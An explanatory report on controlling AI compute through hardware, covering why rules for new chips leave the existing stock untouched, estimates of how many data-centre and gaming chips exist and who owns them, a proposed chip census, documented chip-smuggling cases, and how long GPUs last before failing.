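# Existing computer hardware and the problem of retrofitting controls

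## Why rules for new chips leave old chips untouched

Training an advanced AI model takes a lot of specialised hardware that only a few companies make, so many proposals for controlling AI start with the chips. A government, or a coalition of governments, would require chipmakers to build in a way to check where a chip is, what it is computing, or whether its owner has permission to run it. This requirement is easiest to impose on chips not yet made. It leaves unchanged the existing stock, meaning the chips and computers already sold and still able to run when the rule takes effect.

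Retrofitting means adding a control to a device after its sale, by changing its software or physically altering the machine. If retrofitting fails, regulators have to take old machines from their owners or wait for them to wear out, and in the meantime people can use them for whatever the rule forbids. How well any of this works depends on engineering and administration, not on whether there are good reasons for the restriction.

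### The hardware

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and most of its programs. It handles varied instructions quickly, a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Manufacturers developed GPUs to draw images for video games, but GPUs also work well for neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, because neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers.

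Consumer GPUs are those that individuals buy, mainly for games. Data-centre AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, are built for AI work in servers and have more memory, as well as fast connections to other chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, estimates in its *Summary* of a draft AI treaty that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, so ten chips that each have a tenth of an H100's power count as one H100-equivalent.

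The line between gaming GPUs and data-centre GPUs is partly commercial. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Gaming GPUs can be cheaper, and export controls may not cover them. A rule aimed at high-end data-centre AI chips would still leave almost all other electronics unaffected, because those chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate the paper cites.

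Two layers of software sit between a chip and the programs that use it. Firmware is stored on the device and starts and manages the hardware. A driver runs on the host computer and passes work from the operating system to the GPU. Manufacturers can change both after a sale, but they cannot change the circuits. Many chips also have secure boot, which checks the manufacturer's cryptographic signature on the firmware at start-up and blocks firmware that fails the check. Some support attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and of the firmware it is running.

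Manufacturers added these features for commercial reasons. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the examples of iPhones, which use them to block unauthorised applications, and Google, which uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. In both cases the owner or the maker wants the check to work. A restriction on AI may instead have to work against the owner, who has the machine in hand and plenty of time. CNAS warned that commercial versions of these features generally do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

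Large training runs need many chips because one chip is far too slow. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, though a training run might get only 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 800 years to reach the EU's figure, and 10,000 of them would need about a month. In the usual method, each chip processes part of the data and works out how the model's internal numbers should change. All the chips must combine their changes before each new step, so the links between them must carry a lot of data quickly. O'Gara and colleagues write that frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s for a system.

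That requirement makes a large training site conspicuous and a million scattered gaming PCs a poor substitute for one. The requirement may weaken, because developers are working on ways to train across several distant clusters with slower links. O'Gara and colleagues expect that progress there would make many more owners' hardware relevant to controls.

### Who wants to restrict computing, and why

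People who disagree about what to restrict tend to agree on restricting it through hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the three usual reasons. Computing power is detectable, because training needs physical sites that draw a lot of electricity; excludable, because a seller can be forbidden to supply someone; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict, because anyone who has them can copy them.

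Some safety researchers want to halt dangerous advances in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's full draft treaty, cites the risks of human extinction from AI systems that nobody can control, geopolitical instability, and misuse by malicious actors. It would keep the halt in place until development could go ahead without those risks. Other researchers prefer a monitored regime, in which large training runs may continue but developers have to prove what they are doing. O'Gara and colleagues lean this way, and would start with verifiable reports on how much computation a developer has used and where the chips are, keeping compulsory licences for cases where the danger justifies them.

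Governments already restrict chips for a different purpose. Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow a military and economic rival. Smuggling has followed. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill against it, the Chip Security Act, in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, one supporter described the aim as "denying our adversaries access to computing power". By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill and two other export measures to the annual defence act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,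 2026). None of the three was yet law.

A June 2026 version of the chip-security text would cover only some existing chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed by a Republican congressman from Michigan, would have the Commerce Department require a means of detecting diversion on AI data-centre chips when somebody exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It would therefore apply to an old chip that changes hands abroad, but not to one that stays where it is. The department could also check the location of chips exported earlier and keep a record of them. The text does not cover chips inside the United States or chips that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centres, and it does not direct the department to require a kill switch.

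A ruler, or a leading developer with enough influence over the rules, could also use these tools to restrict computing and deny challengers the means to compete. Under an operating licence, one of the stronger controls that CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid cryptographic key, which its owner has to renew. Whoever issues the keys can refuse one to a reckless laboratory, but can just as easily refuse one to a commercial rival or an opposition movement, because the technical process is the same.

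O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that giving regulators too much power "could bring its own risks", including surveillance, the suppression of legitimate business and limits on personal freedom. They also list the concentration of power among the dangers of AI itself. Dividing the authority is a partial safeguard. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a design for a licensing system on chips, raises the possibility of requiring cryptographic consent from several parties before a chip may run. This protects a challenger only if the parties are independent.

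### Stock and flow

A stock is the quantity that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the quantity that enters or leaves it over a period. A new-production rule requires controls only on chips made after a given date, so it affects the flow of new chips but not the existing stock.

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power today and factories add 50 units a year. For simplicity, assume no chip ever breaks or goes out of use. The table compares a new-production rule that starts at once with the same rule after a two-year delay. The percentages show the uncontrolled share, which is the part of all computing power outside the controls.

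| Years from today | All computing power | Uncontrolled, rule starts today | Uncontrolled, rule starts in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 100 (100%) |
| 2 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 200 (100%) |
| 4 | 300 | 100 (33%) | 200 (67%) |
| 8 | 500 | 100 (20%) | 200 (40%) |

A two-year delay permanently doubles the amount of hardware that escapes the controls. The share that escapes falls over time in both columns, because controlled chips keep arriving and the old ones make up less of the total.

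Some delay is likely even after a government decides to act, because the best controls do not exist yet. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequately secure hardware. Ansari, writing in April 2026, repeats that range and adds a further 4 years before the new chips would be widespread enough. The *Embedded Off-Switches* design would put thousands of small security blocks into upcoming generations of chips, each checking separately for permission to run. An earlier firmware version of the idea would be quicker to deploy, but a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip would have fewer points to defeat.

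O'Gara and colleagues worry that factories are making chips without controls in growing numbers, and that the longer controls take, the more chips there will be that are harder to govern. They conclude that approaches needing major changes to chip design are less promising, because these could take several years to reach production, and that anything a regulator could retrofit to existing chips, or even to some of them, is "especially valuable".

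In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) is much less worried about the same difficulty. Gomes wants AI models to remain available for anyone to download, with safeguards in the hardware instead of restrictions on access, so old hardware without safeguards is a problem for the proposal. Gomes concedes that a significant fraction of the world's computing power would be outside the rules during a transition, and calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one". If every new AI chip comes with controls, the ungoverned fraction shrinks as those chips spread. Gomes cites two precedents, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the end of leaded petrol. Both set stricter standards for new production and allowed a transition lasting years.

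Both are right in the toy example, because O'Gara and colleagues are concerned with the number of units that never go away (100 or 200), while Gomes is concerned with the percentage those units represent.

### What counts as porous

A regime is porous if it leaves enough hardware uncontrolled for someone to do what it forbids. What the regime forbids determines whether to measure the uncontrolled hardware as a quantity or as a share of the total.

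A small share of the world's chips could be enough to break a ban on large training runs. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices. On the same assumptions as before, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, while 10,000 of them, properly linked, would take about three days. In a world with ten million H100-equivalents (a round number chosen for illustration), those 10,000 chips would be 0.1% of the total, so a regime could control 99.9% of the world's computing power and still fail to prevent a prohibited run. The limit may also need to fall over time, because better algorithms let people train a model of a given ability with less computation.

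The quantity that matters is how much hardware one actor can gather and connect. A larger amount spread thinly across households may be useless for a big training run unless training over slow connections improves considerably.

Old chips' share of total computing power is the better measure when the purpose is to keep a rival behind. An export control can succeed without reducing a rival's computing power to zero, as long as the rival's models stay well short of the leader's. The same is true for a ruler or a dominant company trying to hold off challengers. A challenger with 10,000 old chips is a serious threat to someone who owns 20,000 chips, but a minor one to someone who owns five million. Making more new chips therefore reduces the threat from old ones, provided the leader gets most of the new chips.

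Gomes's precedents fit some aims better than others. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so each reduction helps, but a ban on building a dangerous model fails the first time somebody builds one. Gomes instead suggests starting with signed records of large training runs, regular compliance checks and limits on unauthorised copying of the most capable models. Rules meant mainly for monitoring become more useful with every chip they cover, and they remain useful despite gaps that would defeat a ban. How quickly new chips dilute the existing stock depends on how many chips exist, how long they last and how fast factories add new ones.

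### Five options for a device somebody already owns

A regime that does not want to rely on dilution alone has to decide what to do about the machines themselves. It has five options:

- update the device's firmware or drivers to add a control
- modify the machine physically, or move it to a site where inspectors can watch it
- buy it back from its owner
- seize it, or make it a crime to use it
- exempt it, often called grandfathering, and wait for it to go out of use.

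It can combine them, and it can treat different kinds of device differently.

Options for controlling existing chips differ first in how much of the stock they would reach, measured in H100-equivalents, and in whether that includes machines whose owners want to hide them. Speed also matters, because many of the chips may be out of use before a method that takes five years to organise is ready. A control also has to withstand an owner's attempts to remove it, or at least leave evidence of the removal. Each option needs funding and cooperation: a firmware update requires the manufacturer's signature, and a seizure requires police or inspectors with legal authority where the machine is located. The main drawback of an exemption is the risk that the regime accepts while the old machines keep running.

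Data-centre chips and consumer devices need to be considered separately. A few large owners hold most data-centre chips, in buildings that are hard to hide. Consumer devices are in bedrooms, offices and internet cafés all over the world, and in most cases no authority has a list of their owners.

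## Counting the chips and finding their owners

An inventory of existing chips has to record their number, computing power, owners and locations. Nobody has published a complete one. For data-centre AI chips, outsiders have estimated number and computing power fairly well, ownership less well, and location for under half of the total. For consumer devices, they have little more than sales figures and surveys.

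### Estimating sales from company accounts

The most detailed public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Chipmakers rarely disclose how many they sell, so Epoch's researchers start with revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the procedure for Nvidia, the largest seller. The researchers take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter from data-centre computing hardware, split it among chip models using what the company tells investors, and divide each model's revenue by an estimated price.

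The H100 shows roughly how precise the method is. The H100 and its updated version, the H200, belong to a generation that Nvidia calls Hopper, to which the method assigns about $126 billion of revenue. That makes 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion, not counting China, or $25,000 each. The estimate therefore matches Huang's number of chips only at a higher price than his figures imply. Rounding or revenue from other server parts may explain the gap, but Nvidia is the company for which Epoch has the best evidence.

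Other makers disclose less. Google designs its TPUs but buys them through another chip company, Broadcom, so You and colleagues estimate Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts and divide it by a chip price calculated from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. (At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.) For Amazon, they start with the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses and guess that these chips are around half of the total. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, who disagree, to reach a best estimate of about 800,000 Ascend AI chips made in 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000.

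To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. (These operations use numbers stored in eight binary digits, a low-precision format that leading developers now use widely.) Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most of the resulting estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The database leaves out gaming GPUs and smaller AI chipmakers, and does not subtract chips that have failed or gone out of use.

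### How many data-centre chips exist, and who has them

Epoch AI's total for global AI compute passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. About 16 million of those were in operation at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. A regulator would need the sales figure, because a chip in a warehouse can be running a few months later.

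The total has grown quickly, though estimates of the rate have come down. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* fitted a trend to quarterly sales and found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a jump of roughly six times in 2023. In November its *Data Insights*, a running list of short findings, reported that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents sold by the autumn of 2025 would have grown to about 40 million by the autumn of 2026. This is an extrapolation, but Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

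Fast growth makes record-keeping easier in one respect. If the stock of chips grows to 2.5 times its size in a year, 60% of it is less than a year old, and the sellers probably still have the invoices.

Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about a quarter. A government that could compel all five to cooperate would reach most of the stock. The remaining 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, would be harder to trace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns part of it to Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies and AI developers, and lists a significant minority of the world total under "Other".

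Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and rented nearly all of them. A retrofit has to go through the owner or whoever runs the building, since a tenant usually cannot change a machine's firmware or let inspectors in.

An owner's nationality is also weak evidence of where the machines are, because US cloud companies build abroad. Epoch AI's researchers look for sites in company announcements, news reports, satellite images and building permits. An earlier list of large clusters, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10–20% of existing capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, which leaves the public without an address for more than half of that power. The companies know the addresses, and a government with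 jurisdiction over them could demand a list.

### Consumer devices and ordinary servers

PCs, phones and gaming cards have no equivalent of the big five owners. An analyst can estimate how many are in use by adding up several years of shipments and subtracting the devices that have probably been retired, but the result depends heavily on how long people keep them. The games platform Steam publishes a monthly hardware survey, which is a good guide to which graphics cards are popular among users who agree to take part, but it gives no total and misses most office machines. The figures below are orders of magnitude for the mid-2020s, with ranges wide enough to allow for these difficulties.

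| Device | Sold per year | In use | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop graphics cards | 30–45 million | 100–250 million | Second-hand sales, and cards left in old machines |
| PCs, including laptops | 250–300 million | About 1.5 billion | Old machines that people keep but rarely switch on |
| Servers of all kinds | 10–15 million | 50–100 million | Cloud companies that build their own and publish no counts |
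| Smartphones | About 1.2 billion | 4–7 billion | Whether the count is of handsets, users or subscriptions |

Each of these devices except the graphics card contains at least one CPU, so CPUs number in the billions. Most of these CPUs are of little use for training large models. Gaming cards are the most important part of the dispersed stock for AI.

Epoch's formula can convert a year's sales of gaming cards, assumed here to be 35 million, into H100-equivalents. An H100 has a peak rate of nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A mainstream gaming card reaches about 120 trillion, or 6% of that, and the most powerful card on sale reaches about 800 trillion, or 40%. (Advertisements for gaming cards often give a rate for 4-bit numbers and assume that the chip can skip zeros, which can inflate the comparison fourfold.) The total therefore depends on the mix of cards sold. Most people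 buy cheaper cards, but the exact mix in this table is an assumption.

| Type of card | Cards sold | H100-equivalents per card | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 25 million | 0.06 | 1.5 million |
| Upper-middle | 8 million | 0.15 | 1.2 million |
| Top | 2 million | 0.4 | 0.8 million |
| All | 35 million | 0.1 on average | 3.5 million |

The average of a tenth of an H100 per card is at the low end of MIRI's estimate for consumer PC hardware. At the high end, a third of an H100, a year's gaming cards would total nearly 12 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so sales that year were around 13 million. On paper, a year's gaming cards add at least a quarter as much computing power as a year's data-centre chips.

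In practice, gaming cards add far less for training than a conversion based on arithmetic speed suggests, because the conversion ignores how quickly data reaches the chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while gaming cards typically have between 8 and 32, so a large model has to be split across many more of them. The cards then have to exchange data constantly, and a home internet connection is thousands of times slower than the links between H100s in a server, so most of the cards would spend most of their time waiting for data. They are also unavailable when their owners switch them off or play games.

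### A census of existing chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mainly propose giving new AI chips a dedicated security processor that can prove what the chip is doing. They expect many recent chips without this processor to remain in circulation, and suggest that an international body conduct "some form of 'census'" of them to replace estimates with a register.

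The census would start with the chipmakers' records. These identify the first buyer, who is often not the final owner, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro buy chips and build them into servers. According to an estimate cited by You et al., servers assembled by Nvidia itself brought in only 20% of its data-centre revenue in 2023. Census staff would therefore also need the server makers' sales records, and sometimes a distributor's. Export paperwork can show part of a chip's route, since export controls require companies to document where controlled chips go.

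Once chips are registered, Aarne and Petrie want inspectors to make random visits to confirm that the owners still have them and have not built them into powerful unregistered clusters. Inspectors would also look for unregistered clusters in data centres and undeclared production at chip factories.

Random checks can work well even if inspectors check few chips. If they check a fraction *p* of registered chips, and *n* of those chips are missing, the chance of discovering at least one gap is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie use this formula for faulty devices leaving a factory. If inspectors check one chip in a thousand, the chance is 63% when 1,000 chips are missing and over 99% when 5,000 are missing. These checks can't find chips that were never registered, because inspectors draw their sample from the register.

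They would set the registration threshold low. Adding a weaker chip to a list takes little effort, and if such chips later turned out to be dangerous, the authorities would already know where to find them. They think defining which chips count is difficult but possible. They cite the export controls the United States adopted in October 2023, whose definition of AI chips covered the relevant chips well enough that evaders moved from legal workarounds to smuggling.

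Aarne and Petrie expect a census to cover a very high share of data-centre AI chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of them in a limited number of large sites. Epoch's ownership figures support that. Aarne and Petrie do not expect perfect coverage, because a government can press companies under its jurisdiction to falsify their records, and nobody can prove that a government has no secret data centre. They hope to reduce the uncounted computing power until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

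They favour exempting consumer GPUs, with some effort to stop any one buyer from accumulating them. They argue that there are probably too few of these cards for large-scale stockpiling, and that a purchase of that size would be obvious. This argument is convincing in the case of a buyer trying to match the largest data centres. The two main sites of the AI company xAI held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and matching them would take nearly 1.4 million top gaming cards.

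The argument for leaving consumer cards out of a census is less convincing for smaller clusters. On paper, a buyer would need 25,000 top cards to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 1% of the yearly sales assumed above, but only 40 to reach MIRI's proposed threshold of 16. Whether the cards can be left out therefore depends on how small a cluster the regime is meant to detect.

### Chips that the records miss

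Chips can drop out of a register innocently, through ordinary resale. A company replaces its servers and sells the old ones to a dealer, who sells them on, while the chipmaker still has the original buyer on file. The chips may also cross several borders. *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, by WireScreen, a company that researches Chinese businesses, describes resellers who offer to ship restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one claims to get them from Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the United States introduced licence requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The licences will create records of new shipments, but not of the chips already in those countries.

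A state has more ways to hide chips than a reseller does. It can acquire them through a front company and install them in a building that isn't on any public list. Aarne and Petrie expect foreign intelligence agencies to search for such sites by examining satellite images, looking for converted industrial buildings, and watching for changes in AI researchers' behaviour that suggest secret work.

Larger clusters are harder to hide because they use more power. The Decoder reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each, and Epoch estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could therefore need up to 140 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. A cluster of 10,000 would need at most 14 megawatts, which a large factory's existing power supply might cover.

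Smuggling into China is the best-documented gap. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into the country in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two routes to get this estimate. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy larger batches from server makers or chipmakers, and send some of the chips on to China. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

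Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate that covers a longer period. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That total is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate combines two calculations. The first, with a median of about 530,000, starts from diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, then corrects for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling. The second, with a median of about 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each probably handles.

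Estimates of the total number of chips smuggled into China depend heavily on how much smuggling is assumed to go unnoticed. Epoch assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of it, with a median of about 25%. If they had found 150,000 H100-equivalents that reached China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at a rate of 10%.

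Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list of alleged diversions. The larger is the Super Micro case of March 2026, in which servers allegedly reached China through Southeast Asia. Epoch notes that the indictment describes $2.5 billion of sales to a front company, but specifically claims that only $510 million of servers reached China. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British think tank BISI, reports that the accused allegedly relied on false documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. It also describes a second US case from the same month, worth $170 million.

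The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recounts that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia then visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, Epoch's list loses well over a third of its computing power, although Epoch's model already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed had smuggled nothing.

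However, Grunewald also relays a claim from two people who know a Megaspeed executive. They told reporters that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

The methods in these cases are as worrying for a census as the numbers. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) finds shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million, declared as "computer components", in June 2026. They intercepted another $12.2 million shipment, labelled as electric components, in October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers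 with AI chips* (2026). A census that relied on export documents would have recorded no AI chips in either shipment. The alleged dummy servers suggest that inspectors would also have to verify the identity of individual chips instead of counting boxes.

A census that missed every smuggled chip in Epoch's median estimate could still cover about 97% of the world's AI computing power. The missing 3% would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, if someone could bring the chips together.

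### How an undercount would show itself

The most direct way to count missing chips is to take the number the makers have produced and subtract those on the register and those verifiably destroyed. This requires the makers' own serial numbers. Estimates from revenue are too coarse, since a 10% error on 20 million H100-equivalents is 2 million, or three times Epoch's median figure for smuggling.

Trade statistics offer a cruder version of the same test, because two countries record each shipment between them. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but it can't establish how many chips were smuggled, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent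 reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

Electricity demand provides another check. In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Site visits can also expose a mismatch. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centres holding Megaspeed's servers, but two of the operators said they did not have them.

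Buying or renting chips also leaves records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It also found 50 diverted shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million. These amounts are tiny next to Epoch's estimate, and C4ADS writes that they almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips named in the documents. According to Grunewald, financing documents in China indicate that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

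Finally, the AI models themselves may contain evidence. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found "fingerprints" of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, in Chinese models. Such a trace can point investigators to a developer, but it does not show how many chips the developer used or whether they were in China, since Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad, usually legally.

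## How long the hardware keeps working

A regime that exempts old chips relies on them eventually going out of use. A chip's service life, the time it stays in use, can end when the chip breaks, when it costs more to run than it earns, or when its maker stops supporting its software.

A chip remains relevant to a control regime until it breaks down, even if it becomes unprofitable or loses software support. An owner who gives up on an unprofitable chip will often sell it, perhaps to someone who wants computing power for reasons other than profit. A chip without software support can still run the software it already has.

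Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU, cost $10,000 in 2018 and $60 second-hand in March 2026, according to *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 Nvidia stopped supporting the V100's generation of GPUs in new versions of CUDA, its toolkit for programming its GPUs. Cao and colleagues nevertheless built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from second-hand parts and ran language models on it for a year.

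A V100 performs 16-bit operations at about an eighth of an H100's peak rate, so the cluster had the computing power of roughly 16 H100s, which is about MIRI's proposed threshold for monitoring. A copy of the cluster would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, while new hardware with the same computing power would have cost roughly $500,000.

### How often AI chips fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 models, contains some of the best public data on failures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, 419 unexpected interruptions stopped the work. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to faults in the GPUs' memory. An annual rate follows in three steps:

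- 148 + 72 = 220 faults
- 220 ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% of the chips in 54 days
- 1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% a year.

The paper's table mistakenly gives 148 as 30.1% of 419, when the correct figure is 35.3%. The count is probably right, because the counts in the table add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only 95%. If the percentage were right instead, there would have been 126 faulty GPUs, and the annual rate would be about 8%.

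However, 9% is a rate of interruptions, which don't always mean a chip is lost. When an error on one chip stops the whole run, engineers restart the job, often swapping in a spare for the suspect server, and the suspect chip may need only a reset.

A chip can survive some memory errors. A GPU's memory can correct a single wrong bit (a 0 that should be a 1, or the reverse), but usually not two wrong bits close together. When it can't, the GPU's driver blocks off the damaged area of memory. The program using that area crashes, but the chip can run the next program with slightly less memory. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), which describes a system for resuming training on the same hardware, cites two studies of how often a simple restart is enough. A restart resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and could resolve 73% of failures in a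 study of 256 GPUs. Both figures include failures that did not start in a GPU.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the South Korean company Lablup, covers a newer cluster with 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips. It lists ten GPU failures over 55 days in 2025 that the driver identified with an error code. The same calculation as for Llama 3 gives an annual failure rate of 13%. But for every one of those codes, Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

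A count of interruptions also includes some bad machines more than once. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for over half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 interruptions from numerical errors at Meta came from seven servers.

Salpekar and colleagues also report newer data from a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. GPU memory and GPU computing faults caused 205 of the 678 interruptions (30%), or about 254 a year per 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual, the annual rate is 3.2% per chip. Another 122 interruptions involved devices on the server's internal connections. Some of these also came from GPUs, and including all 122 would raise the rate to 5%.

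Meta's engineers had fixed particular causes of failure since Llama 3, but they had also become quicker to isolate malfunctioning GPUs. The failure rate was therefore lower partly because faulty chips were taken out of use sooner.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites a much higher figure from IBM, which said that 2–5% of its AI hardware failed each month and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. This is not a rate of permanent chip loss, because repaired hardware returns to service and servers contain many parts besides GPUs that can break. If every failure were a permanent chip loss, half of a fleet would be gone in one to three years.

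The second-hand V100s give some idea of how chips hold up later in life. Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents in a year and fixed 50 with resets. The other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Losing one GPU in 128 is a rate of 0.8% a year, although a true rate as high as 4% could have produced the same result. The team had also stress-tested the cards before use and discarded the weak ones.

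Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, provides a far larger sample. It ran 18,688 GPUs at a time from 2012 to 2019 and used more than 30,000 in all. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 GPUs from its older batch and found that 4,220 (22%) had failed. More would have failed if the operators had not removed many GPUs that had shown neither of the two types of failure in the data.

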